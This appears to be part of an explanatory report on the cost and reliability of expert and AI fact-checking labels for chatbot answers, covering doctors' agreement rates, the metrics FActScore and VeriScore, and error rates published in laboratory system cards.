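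| Trained fact-checkers working at the doctors' pace | 6 minutes | $30 | $900,000 |
| One doctor per claim | 6 minutes | $130 | $3.9 million |
| Two doctors, plus a third where they disagree | 6 minutes | $130 | $9.0 million |

The totals cover only the raters' pay. Recruiting, training, platform fees and the staff who answer raters' questions all cost extra.

Sending experts fewer passages reduces the cost. Cecil and Freedman had 1,741 passages that contained claims and sent 834 of them to the doctors and fact-checkers. Nearly all of these were passages on which the first raters disagreed or in which an AI model had flagged an error they missed. This removed about half the expert work, but errors that both the first raters and the AI missed usually never reached a doctor.

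### Are there enough experts?

Besides money, a project needs enough available doctors. Thirty thousand hours would take 15 doctors a year of full-time work, or 60 doctors 50 weeks at ten hours a week. A large AI company could probably hire that many. Academic projects work on a much smaller scale. Jung and colleagues used three doctors for their gold set, and Cecil and Freedman recruited 21 general practitioners, who each reviewed between 6 and 135 passages.

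Demand for such people is strong. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, and calls the result both a bonanza and bleak. AITraining.jobs counted 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026. Neither source shows how many qualified doctors or lawyers want this work, or how quickly a company could staff a large project. Pay of up to $300 an hour suggests that some kinds of experts are hard to hire, but it could also reflect unusually difficult tasks.

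The right expert is also a specialist in the relevant condition rather than just any doctor. Cecil and Freedman's questions were about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, but the medical reviewers were general practitioners. Someone who treats cystic fibrosis every week would probably need to look up less, but there are far fewer such people, and they presumably charge more.

### What software charges for the same labels

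AI models can label claims for far less than these prices. Dentan and colleagues estimated that people would need about 100 hours to label all 34,145 claims in their dataset, which would cost about $2,500 at an assumed $25 an hour. They instead had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, label the claims for roughly $50.

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *When Models Lie, We Learn*. They built PsiloQA, a dataset of about 70,000 chatbot answers in 14 languages, and had GPT-4o mark the wrong words in each answer. They estimate that this labelling cost $535, or less than a cent per answer. They estimate that human labels for the roughly 5,900 answers in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, an earlier dataset, cost about $3,000, or about 50 cents per answer.

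The $3,000 estimate is a rough guess, because the RAGTruth paper doesn't state the total, and the estimate looks too low. Two annotators labelled each answer, and each earned $25 an hour. At that rate, $3,000 pays for 120 hours, or 36 seconds for each annotator to read an answer, compare it with its source passages and mark the errors. If they took longer, the human labels cost more and the gap is wider.

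In both projects, though, the AI models had an easier job because they were given text from the relevant Wikipedia page, so the prices don't include an open-ended search for evidence. Dentan and colleagues also discarded every answer on which their two models disagreed about even one claim. This left only 61% of the claims, and the discarded answers tended to be longer. Discarding these answers is a sensible way to build a clean test set, but a developer who needs to know whether a particular answer gives a dangerous dose can't do the same, and experts may well be most useful when the models disagree.

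Even so, the gap is so large that considerable extra expense would not close it. For example, splitting long medical conclusions into self-contained claims takes several AI steps, and Jung and colleagues reduced the cost from 35 to 13 cents per conclusion. At that price, 10,000 answers would cost $1,300. Searching for each claim would add to the total, but $3.9 million is 3,000 times that $1,300.

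### Why the bill comes back

Factuality labels apply to particular pieces of text, so when a new model writes answers with different errors, someone has to check those too. This happens even within a single training run, because labels on a model's early answers become a poorer guide to its mistakes as it learns.

Good reference answers stay useful longer. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 3,414 tasks in Chinese law for AI agents that can search statutes and cases. Two legal experts each worked four to six hours a day for 21 days, a total of 170 to 250 hours. That comes to three or four minutes per task, which is fast for legal work, partly because many tasks came from older tests whose answers the experts only had to verify.

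All that time went into the answer key. The researchers then tested 18 AI systems, which makes about 61,000 attempts if every system tried every task. Even at three minutes per attempt, experts would have needed about 3,000 more hours to check them for errors, so the researchers used an AI judge. The same answer key can be used to test new systems, but their attempts will still need to be judged.

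The same arithmetic applies to Jung and colleagues' tests of their AI systems on 268 health questions. If each answer contains two dozen claims, a doctor would need about 640 hours to check one system's answers, at a cost of roughly $84,000 at $130 an hour. They first tested eight systems, several under more than one set of conditions, and later added newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol. They used an AI judge for all of them.

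Expert labels can also go out of date as facts change. Cochrane reconsiders the evidence behind its reviews every two years, although most conclusions stay the same. The law can change overnight. One of the errors Zhou and colleagues give as an example is the statement that China's general limitation period for civil claims is two years. The period is now three years, but it was two until 2017. A developer who kept training on labels from before the change would penalise models for giving the right answer.

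Finally, expertise doesn't transfer well between fields, countries or languages. The experts behind LexAgentHallu know Chinese law. A version for England or the United States would need different lawyers and new tasks, and probably new categories of error, because courts there rely much more on precedent. Medicine is similarly divided. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts its test questions into 26 specialties, from neurology to nuclear medicine.

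Covering many languages can be a problem even for projects that use AI labels. PsiloQA covers 14 languages, but Rykov and colleagues had people directly check GPT-4o's labels on only 100 answers, all in English. They tested the other languages indirectly, by training error detectors on the AI labels and scoring the detectors on a separate multilingual dataset with human labels.

### Buying a few hundred labels instead

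Nobody has to pay experts for all 300,000 claims. A developer can have experts label a small random sample, measure how often an AI fact-checker agrees with them, and use the AI for the rest if the agreement is good enough. The margin of error on the measured agreement, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the agreement rate and n is the number of claims the experts labelled. If the AI agrees with the experts on 90% of 400 claims, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. At six minutes and $130 an hour, one doctor can label those 400 claims for $5,200.

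The number of claims that the AI will label afterwards doesn't appear in the formula. A sample of 400 says as much about 300,000 claims as about 30,000, provided that they are the same kind of claim. Extra precision is expensive, because halving the margin takes four times as many labels, but few projects need to know the agreement rate to within a fraction of a point. (Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so it is better to take a few claims from many answers than all the claims from a few.)

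Most of the studies in this section did something similar. Jung and colleagues had doctors label 248 claims, then used the labels to choose and test the AI judge. At six minutes per claim for each of two doctors, the labeling takes about 50 hours and costs about $6,400 at $130 an hour, not including the third doctor's pay. Dentan and colleagues had two people label 200 of the answers they kept. For LexAgentHallu, three qualified lawyers checked 1,395 of the AI judge's decisions.

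Experts can improve the cheap labels as well as measure their quality. Geng and colleagues wanted a checklist for each of about 50,000 medical questions, covering accuracy and other qualities such as completeness and safety. An AI model drafted the checklists, and medical professionals corrected a batch of 500. The corrected checklists then went into the model's instructions as examples for the next batch, and the cycle repeated. In the end, 96.4% of the checklists passed expert review. A second AI model used them to judge answers and matched the experts' judgments 93.2% of the time. Physicians labelled every answer only in a separate test set of 795 questions.

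This is a convincing reply to the $3.9 million bill, and a large project probably has no realistic alternative. But a small sample contains few false claims, so it gives only a rough estimate of how often the AI catches them, which matters most here. Of the 129 claims that Jung and colleagues' doctors checked against Cochrane reviews, only 19 contradicted the review. With so few, a single claim changes the estimated share of contradictions that the AI judge catches by more than five percentage points. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are false, a developer who wants 100 false ones in the sample has to pay for about 2,000 labels. At the doctors' pace and pay, those labels would take 200 hours and cost $26,000, still under 1% of the full bill.

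The sample also goes out of date, as any set of labels does. An AI fact-checker that does well on one chatbot's answers about children's infections may do worse on a newer chatbot, whose mistakes are subtler, or on questions about tax law, so a developer has to keep buying small samples for each field and each major new model.

With so few expert labels, each one matters more. A doctor's mistake affects only one claim in a set of 300,000, but in a gold set of 129 it can make the AI look wrong when it was right. A developer may then choose a worse fact-checker and use it on everything else.

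## How reliable are experts' factuality labels?

Doctors have the medical knowledge to check a claim, but they may still overlook an error or trust a faulty memory. When Cecil and Freedman had several kinds of people check medical answers, a typical medical professional found only about one in eight of the errors that later reviewers confirmed, while the AI researchers on the same project found more than a third. For many specialist questions, an expert's judgment is the best label available, so it matters how often that judgment is wrong and why.

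### One set of answers, several kinds of checker

Cecil and Freedman collected 541 answers from three chatbots to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. For 140 of the answers, they had told the chatbot to include a factual error. They split each answer at its line breaks, into about eight passages per answer. The first raters were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical jobs and six AI researchers.

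At least two people rated each of 1,741 passages that contained claims. Their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.15, not far above the 0 expected from guessing. All the raters agreed on 77% of the passages, but almost always because they found no error. They unanimously reported an error in only six passages.

GPT-5 then read the passages and reported any errors it suspected. That left 834 passages to review: 402 on which the first raters disagreed, 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged, 35 where everyone seemed to have missed a planted error, and 8 where people had found an error and GPT-5 hadn't. General practitioners reviewed all 834 and confirmed an error in 692 (83%). Trained fact-checkers reviewed the same passages separately and confirmed an error in 596 (71%). Passages reached the reviewers only if something suggested an error, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary chatbot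 answers.

The table gives the share of confirmed errors that each kind of checker had found.

| Who looked for errors | Of errors the doctors confirmed | Of errors the fact-checkers confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 11% |
| Students | 22% | 23% |
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |

The medical professionals may have done worst because they could rely on what they already knew, whereas the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer. The groups read different passages, so the exact differences between them are unreliable, but searching for a source may help labelers more than medical training does on questions like these.

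Reviewers upheld about 90% of the errors GPT-5 reported. It still missed 20% to 29% of the confirmed errors, including some that people caught. All the figures in the table are probably too high, since they leave out most errors that nobody suspected. GPT-5 had a further advantage because passages were chosen for review partly based on the errors it reported. In nine new runs, it typically found 67% of the errors doctors had confirmed and 74% of those fact-checkers had confirmed.

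The first raters weren't expected to find some of the errors they missed. They were told they didn't need to verify references, while the doctors who reviewed the passages could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Citations came up in the comments on 21% of the passages where doctors confirmed an error.

The doctors' verdicts have a weakness too, because nearly a quarter of their "error" verdicts depend on a comment that the doctor had not checked. The doctors first judged each passage from memory and reported an error 65% of the time. They then read the earlier comments, without knowing which came from people and which from GPT-5. Doctors who had seen no error, or who had said they would need to do research, judged the passage again, assuming the comments were correct. This raised the share of "error" verdicts to 85%.

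Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an existing dataset in which experts had marked errors in chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Doctors reviewed 124 passages on which GPT-5 and the original experts disagreed. They upheld 51 of the 65 errors that only GPT-5 had reported, including a statement that bleeding after amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus, is normal. They rejected 27 of the 59 errors that only the original experts had reported. The doctors used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's, so not all of the 51 were oversights by the original experts. But a broader definition should have led the doctors to reject fewer errors, so it doesn't easily explain the 27.

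### What 81% agreement is worth

Two doctors judged each of 114 passages in the review. Both reported an error in 90 passages, neither did in 2, and only one did in 22, so they agreed on 92 passages (81%).

To find out how much of that could be chance, count the individual verdicts. There are 228, of which 2 × 90 + 22 = 202 are "error" (88.6%) and 26 are "no error" (11.4%). Two people who handed out verdicts in these proportions without reading anything would agree on this share of the passages:

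0.886² + 0.114² ≈ 0.798

Chance-corrected agreement is the doctors' improvement on that figure, divided by the largest improvement possible:

(0.807 − 0.798) / (1 − 0.798) ≈ 0.045

Krippendorff's alpha, which adds a small correction for sample size, was 0.05. One doctor's verdict barely helped predict the other's. When one said "no error", the other agreed 15% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance.

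The doctors could have scored this low without guessing. Suppose all 114 passages contained an error, and each doctor independently overlooked or excused about one in nine. Both doctors would report an error in about 89 passages, both would miss it in one or two, and they would disagree on 23, which is almost exactly what happened. Such doctors would be right 89% of the time and still score about zero, because the statistic measures how well raters separate bad passages from good ones, and there may have been hardly any good ones. The sample is also small, so the score is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.27).

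The same 81% can mean good agreement when the mix of answers is different. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tests AI on the files of patients with a blood cancer, reports 81% agreement between experts on one group of 32 questions, with a kappa of 0.74. That kappa implies that the experts would agree by chance only about 28% of the time.

The fact-checkers in Cecil and Freedman's review agreed on 137 of 203 passages (67%). This percentage is lower than the doctors', but the corrected figure is higher, at about 0.15, because the fact-checkers used "no error" more often. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a similar mismatch among physicians grading mostly incorrect answers and concludes that no single statistic is enough.

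### Two doctors with the same source

Experts can disagree even when they check claims against the same source, which should make agreement easier. In a study by Jung and colleagues, two doctors compared each claim with the same Cochrane review and labelled it supported, contradicted or not supported. They gave the same label to 69% of 129 claims (kappa 0.52). They agreed more often, on 83% of 119 items (kappa 0.66), when they only had to say whether an AI answer covered a point from the review's conclusions.

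Agreement limits accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two doctors give a claim different labels, at most one of them is right. So if they agree on a share *a* of the claims, their average accuracy can't be higher than

(1 + a) / 2

With *a* at 0.69, the limit is 84.5%. If each claim has one right label, at least 15% of these doctors' labels were wrong before anyone settled the disagreements. The true figure could be higher, because the doctors may have made some of the same mistakes.

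Because the two doctors sometimes disagreed, even a perfect AI judge could match them at most 84.5% of the time on average. Jung and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 mini as their judge. It matched one doctor on 71% of the claims and the other on 68%, about as often as the doctors matched each other. It read only the reviews' abstracts and plain-language summaries, while the doctors had the full reviews.

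A third doctor settled the disagreements, and the judge matched 83% of the final labels. If the third doctor always sided with one of the first two, the first two would match 84.5% of those labels on average, so the judge did almost as well as an individual doctor. But its score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same labels to pick the best of many combinations of model, prompt and settings.

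### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements come from oversights. In Cecil and Freedman's data, a chatbot listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. A doctor saw no error until GPT-5 pointed out in a comment that ulcerative colitis typically doesn't cause them. The doctor then wrote, "I was initially wrong".

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, had seven annotators with medical degrees or similar expertise mark errors in AI responses to 20 published hospital cases. Although the annotators had detailed definitions and examples, the overlap between their error labels averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). In one patient history, an annotator noticed that the AI had left out a gastric bypass. Another objected that it had ignored the timing of two doctor's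 visits, and a third that it had misplaced some findings in the timeline.

These three annotators didn't contradict one another. A majority vote would have discarded all three errors, since only one person reported each. When annotators overlook errors, it works better to pool everyone's findings and have someone check the list, which is roughly what Cecil and Freedman did.

Experts may also rely on different evidence. One chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue. A fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of this and judged the claim a fabrication. A doctor who reviewed the same passage said long-term fatigue was a possible complication. Asking both to share their evidence might settle such a disagreement. A project can also specify in advance which source to use, but then the label shows only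 whether that source supports the claim.

Raters can disagree even when they check claims against a fixed source. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), four freelancers checked each claim against a set of nine or ten news articles, while one of the researchers checked the same claims with access to the full collection. Agreement (alpha) was 0.49 overall, not counting the researcher's labels on claims that needed the extra articles. It was 0.68 for claims on which nobody reported being unsure and 0.38 for the rest, so asking raters to mark their doubts is a low-cost way to find labels that need a second look. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found some plain mistakes and some reasonable differences of interpretation.

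Two experts can accept the same facts and still disagree about what counts as an error. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety test for AI systems that advise on cancer treatment, two oncologists labeled 50 cases. One matched the test's own labels on all 50 and the other on 34. The paper suggests that one may have applied the written definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice.

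Many such disagreements don't matter much. In the myeloma study, 39% of the disagreements sent to adjudication involved equivalent answers, another 36% made no clinical difference, and only 8% were clinically significant.

Clearer instructions should help most when experts disagree about where to draw the line between labels. In Jung and colleagues' study, doctors discussed their disagreements after a first round of labeling, and the researchers refined the guidelines. Agreement then rose from 64% on the first 50 claims to 72% on 79 new ones, but with so few claims, that rise could easily be chance.

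Agreement can be very high when the task leaves little to interpret. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of factual questions in Arabic with verified reference answers, and rewrote or removed any question with several defensible answers. They also set rules for borderline cases, such as counting an answer with the right main point but a wrong supporting detail as containing an error. Kappa between the experts and later reviewers was 0.92. However, the reviewers were checking labels that the experts had already assigned, which makes agreement easier. Questions from real users also aren't filtered for ambiguity.

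Finally, the fact itself may be in dispute. One chatbot said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calorie intake. According to a children's hospital document a fact-checker found, many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than others. The doctor who reviewed the passage wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual amount. Both reviewers marked the passage as wrong because it also contained other mistakes, so their labels match and don't show the dispute over calories. An adjudicator could choose a figure, but that wouldn't settle the medical question. It would be more honest to label the claim "disputed" and attach the sources.

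Genuine medical uncertainty may cause less disagreement than one would expect. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on whether AI health answers met particular criteria. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases. (Many of the criteria concern good practice rather than facts, so this isn't a rate of factual disagreement.) For a subset of the cases, other doctors had noted what was uncertain about the user's question:

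| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which doctors split |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Adding the missing details should therefore prevent some disagreements, but these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagree. Replacing unusually harsh or lenient doctors would do even less. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Some of it could come from doctors being inconsistent, which can't be ruled out because no doctor judged the same case twice. The researchers cite an earlier study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

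### Measuring an AI against imperfect labels

When two experts label a claim differently, adjudication settles on one gold label, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both experts made. Those mistakes can give an accurate AI fact-checker a low score, especially when false claims are rare.

In an invented example, good experts label 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. They miss 10 of the false claims and wrongly mark 19 of the 950 true ones as false, so they are right about 97% of the claims. A perfect fact-checker would flag all 50 false claims and no others. Measured against the experts' labels, its precision would appear to be 80%, because the experts marked only 40 of those 50 as false. It would also appear to catch only 68% of the false claims, because it flagged 40 of the 59 that the experts marked as false.

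Cecil and Freedman's data contain a far more extreme case. Only 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported count as real if the gold labels are the ones on which all the first raters agreed, but adding the doctors' verdicts raises the figure to 90% for the same run. A developer who had stopped after the first round of labeling would have rejected GPT-5 as useless.

Gold labels can also make an AI look more accurate than it is. If a doctor and an AI rely on the same outdated guideline, their shared mistake counts as correct. The risk is greater when experts see the AI's reasoning before they decide, as the doctors did here.

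Developers can limit these problems by keeping every expert's original label and reporting how often the experts agreed. They can also have a specialist recheck the claims on which the AI contradicts the gold label. Rechecking only those claims would favour the AI, because it could correct label errors that lower the AI's score but not those that raise it. The specialist should therefore also recheck a random sample of claims on which the experts and the AI all agreed, and should do so without seeing the earlier labels.

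## How does an AI fact-checker work, and how accurate is it?

An AI fact-checker goes through the same steps as a careful rater, from splitting the answer into claims to judging each one against the evidence. Its labels cost a tiny fraction of a doctor's, so the main question is how often they are right. Published error rates need careful reading because they can measure different things. The best-known checker's error rate is below 2% for a chatbot's average score, but probably nearer 15% for single claims.

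### One answer, from text to score

Here is an invented two-sentence reply to the earlier question about vitamin C:

"Vitamin C is the friendliest of the vitamins, and adults need about 400 mg of it a day. A normal diet provides that, and strawberries are a good source."

The dose is again ten times too high.

A language model first splits the reply into claims. It should find four: vitamin C is the friendliest vitamin, adults need about 400 mg of it a day, a normal diet provides that, and strawberries are a good source. How the model splits the reply affects the final score. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE, an earlier checker, turned a single remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Trivial claims like that one raise the score, while a mistake that appears in several overlapping claims is counted several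 times.

Each claim then has to make sense by itself, because "a normal diet provides that" is useless as a search query. The checker can replace "that" with "400 mg of vitamin C a day" or with "all the vitamin C an adult needs". The health page quoted earlier supports only the second version, so the choice of replacement determines the label. Song and colleagues' checker, VeriScore, reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one by giving the model the user's question and up to four neighbouring sentences. FActScore, which Min and colleagues built for biographies, leaves pronouns as they are and produces claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game." This works because FActScore searches only the Wikipedia page of the person in question.

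Next, the checker drops claims that can't be checked, here the remark about friendliness. VeriScore keeps only claims about a specific event or state in the real world and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. SAFE had a separate relevance filter, which also removed some claims worth checking. When three people compared the two systems' lists of claims, they preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. The number of claims left to check depends heavily on the kind of text. VeriScore found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories.

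VeriScore then uses the claim as a Google query and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results, but not the pages themselves. A search for the 400 mg claim might well return pages about high-dose supplements instead of the daily requirement. In a test with human annotators, the top result helped settle the claim about 36% of the time, and the tenth only 13%.

Finally, a language model compares each claim with the evidence. If the search finds the sources quoted earlier, and the checker has read "that" as 400 mg, the result looks like this:

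| Claim | Evidence | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults need about 400 mg of vitamin C a day | Health page gives 40 mg | Unsupported (contradicted) |
| A normal diet provides 400 mg of vitamin C a day | Health page says only that diet should supply the 40 mg | Unsupported (no evidence) |
| Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C | Food database lists 58.8 mg per 100 g | Supported |

One claim in three has support. With the other reading of "that", it would be two in three.

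VeriScore gives contradicted and inconclusive claims the same label because contradictions were rare. Of 320 claims that people checked against the search results, 55% were supported, 3% were contradicted and 42% were inconclusive. A low score from such a checker therefore mostly means that it didn't find supporting evidence, not that it proved the chatbot wrong.

All this takes many calls to a language model. Song and colleagues report that SAFE needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes an attempt to build a faster version of VeriScore.

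### Why the score shouldn't reward silence

FActScore is the share of claims that the source supports:

f(y) = (claims in answer y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. Prompts that it declined to answer don't count.

The score measures only precision, so a chatbot can raise it by saying less. An answer with two claims, both supported, scores 100%, while one with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 90% despite containing nine times as many supported claims. In Min and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, both scored around 40%, but Vicuna's biographies contained 46 claims on average and Alpaca's 17. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of refusals next to the score.

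VeriScore builds the amount of information into the score. If an answer contains N claims and S of them have support, then

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision. R is recall, here a measure of whether the answer says enough. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low, and it is 0 if no claim has support. K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to that kind of question. With K at 15, three invented answers would score as follows:

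| Answer | Claims | Supported | P | R | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 2 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 24% |
| Full | 20 | 18 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Padded | 40 | 24 | 60% | 100% | 75% |

The difference is large in practice. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that makes a model decline when it is likely to be wrong. With this method, the average VeriScore of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 66% to 30%.

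VeriScore may instead reward extra claims too much. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K), and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. A model that scores 80% would therefore gain by adding a claim that has only a 45% chance of being right, which is a poor incentive for medical advice.

Both scores also give every claim the same weight. A wrong dose costs an answer no more than a wrong remark about strawberries.

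### Accurate averages, less accurate labels

Min and colleagues arrived at the error of less than 2% by comparing FActScore's automatic version with human labels. People found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. The error is the difference between one of these percentages and the automatic checker's estimate of it.

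An AI fact-checker can correctly estimate the percentage of claims that are supported even when it mislabels many of them. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported, and the checker wrongly rejects 10 of those and wrongly accepts 10 of the other 40. Its estimate is still 60%, because the 20 wrong labels cancel out.

The 2% figure also depends on using different versions of the checker for different chatbots. One version, based on a Llama model, was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. A simpler version was off by only 0.1 points for PerplexityAI, but by 14 and 17 for the other two. No version stayed below 2 points for all three, so a developer with a new chatbot and no human labels wouldn't know which version to trust.

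Min and colleagues measured how well each checker spots individual unsupported claims. They again used an F1 score, but this one combines the share of the checker's flags that are right with the share of unsupported claims that it flags. The best checker was ChatGPT with five Wikipedia passages to read. The F1 column below comes directly from the paper, and the other figures are estimates that assume the checker flagged as many claims as people did.

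| Biographies by | Unsupported claims | Checker's F1 | Labels that are right | Labels that would be right if it accepted everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 56% | 87.5% | 86% | 44% |
| ChatGPT | 41% | 80.2% | 84% | 59% |
| PerplexityAI | 18% | 65.8% | 88% | 82% |

The estimates work like this. The paper gives the F1 of a checker that flags everything, and that reveals the share of unsupported claims, u. The share of wrong labels is then 2u(1 − F1). (For PerplexityAI, u is lower than the 71.5% score would suggest, partly because that score counts irrelevant claims as failures.)

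About 85% of the labels were right. PerplexityAI's row is the most relevant to current chatbots because most of its claims were true. On those claims, the checker was barely more accurate than accepting everything, which would catch no errors. About a third of the claims it flagged were supported, and it missed about a third of the unsupported ones. Min and colleagues found that most of this checker's mistakes across the three chatbots were unsupported claims that it accepted.

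These models are from 2023. Newer ones should do better, but they aren't necessarily good checkers. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) tested four more recent open models against the same human labels. The human labels gave PerplexityAI 71.5%, while the models' estimates ranged from 52.6% with Qwen to 82.4% with Olmo. Qwen's estimate for InstructGPT, 42.8%, was almost exactly right.

All four checkers nevertheless ranked the three chatbots correctly. Rankings vary much less between checkers than scores do. GPT-4's biographies scored 73% and 60% with Min and colleagues' two main checkers, but 50% with Lage and Ostermann's. Across ten models, the new checker's scores still correlated at over 0.99 with those of each old one. Error rates reported by two companies therefore can't be compared if they come from different checkers.

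### What the laboratories measure

The most informative account from a large laboratory is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for minor and major factual errors in the answers. OpenAI published these rates, with web browsing switched on for the models under test:

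| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main (its fast successor) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking (its reasoning successor) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column helps show whether a model made fewer errors simply by making fewer claims. The fast GPT-5 model made about a sixth fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o, which probably explains part of the drop in answers with a major error. The reasoning model's improvement is too large to explain this way.

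To validate the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims it had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which it took as a reason for confidence in the grader. That fits Cecil and Freedman's results, in which GPT-5 found far more errors than the medical professionals. But inspecting the disagreements can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed.

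The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the low error rates. If the grader and the people disagreed on 25% of claims, one side must have rejected each of those claims. But on ordinary traffic the grader rejected only between 4.5% and 13% of claims. So either the people rejected many claims that the grader accepted, or the validation sample contained more errors than ordinary traffic does. The description doesn't include the sample size or how often each side rejected a claim, so nobody outside OpenAI can use the 75% to calculate a margin of error for the 4.5%. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the same grader judged all of them.

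OpenAI published the grader's full instructions for public test questions. The o3 model first lists the relevant real-world claims, each as a self-contained sentence. In the instructions' example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims. Then o3 checks the claims in batches of ten, with up to three web searches per claim. It marks each claim as true, false or unsure and supplies links and snippets as evidence. Because o3 also receives the original answer, a claim counts as an error only if the evidence contradicts that answer too. This sensibly guards against the rewriting problem in the vitamin C example, where the checker could have added 400 mg to a sentence that didn't clearly state that amount.

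OpenAI has since changed its approach. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), it tested the model on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in everyday use, and reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the same test.

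Flagged conversations are a hard and realistic test, but a biased one, because users flag only the errors they notice. If some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test also includes questions chosen because that model got them wrong, so a new model that was no more accurate overall would look better by comparison.

The launch announcement for Astra gave an overall hallucination rate, which changed twice in about a day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's error rate was about a third of Sol's under the original figures and about a fifth under the revised ones. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact set-up, which is fair, but a few points is as large as Astra's rate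 itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card had "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

Anthropic has published results for Claude Mythos Preview on questions with short, known answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions from Google, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically important fields. On a deliberately hard Google test in 12 languages, the model answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared.

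Having a reference answer for each question makes grading much easier and lets outsiders repeat the test. But results on short answers are weak evidence about long ones. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were supported less often than claims near the beginning, possibly because early mistakes lead to later ones.

### When the evidence is missing, wrong or too specialised

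Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their best checker for single claims, and most came from a lack of direct evidence rather than poor judgment. In 21 cases, the passages the checker had retrieved contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In five, other passages distracted it from the right one. In only one case, the checker had just the right evidence and still misjudged the claim.

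A checker can reject some claims, such as the claim that Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, only by noticing that the relevant pages never mention them. A search engine that returns the ten best-matching snippets isn't designed to show that something is missing.

The sources a fact-checker uses also have gaps. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found that three were true, including one about a memoir listed on Google Books. These gaps matter most for obscure subjects, where chatbots also make the most mistakes. The share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned.

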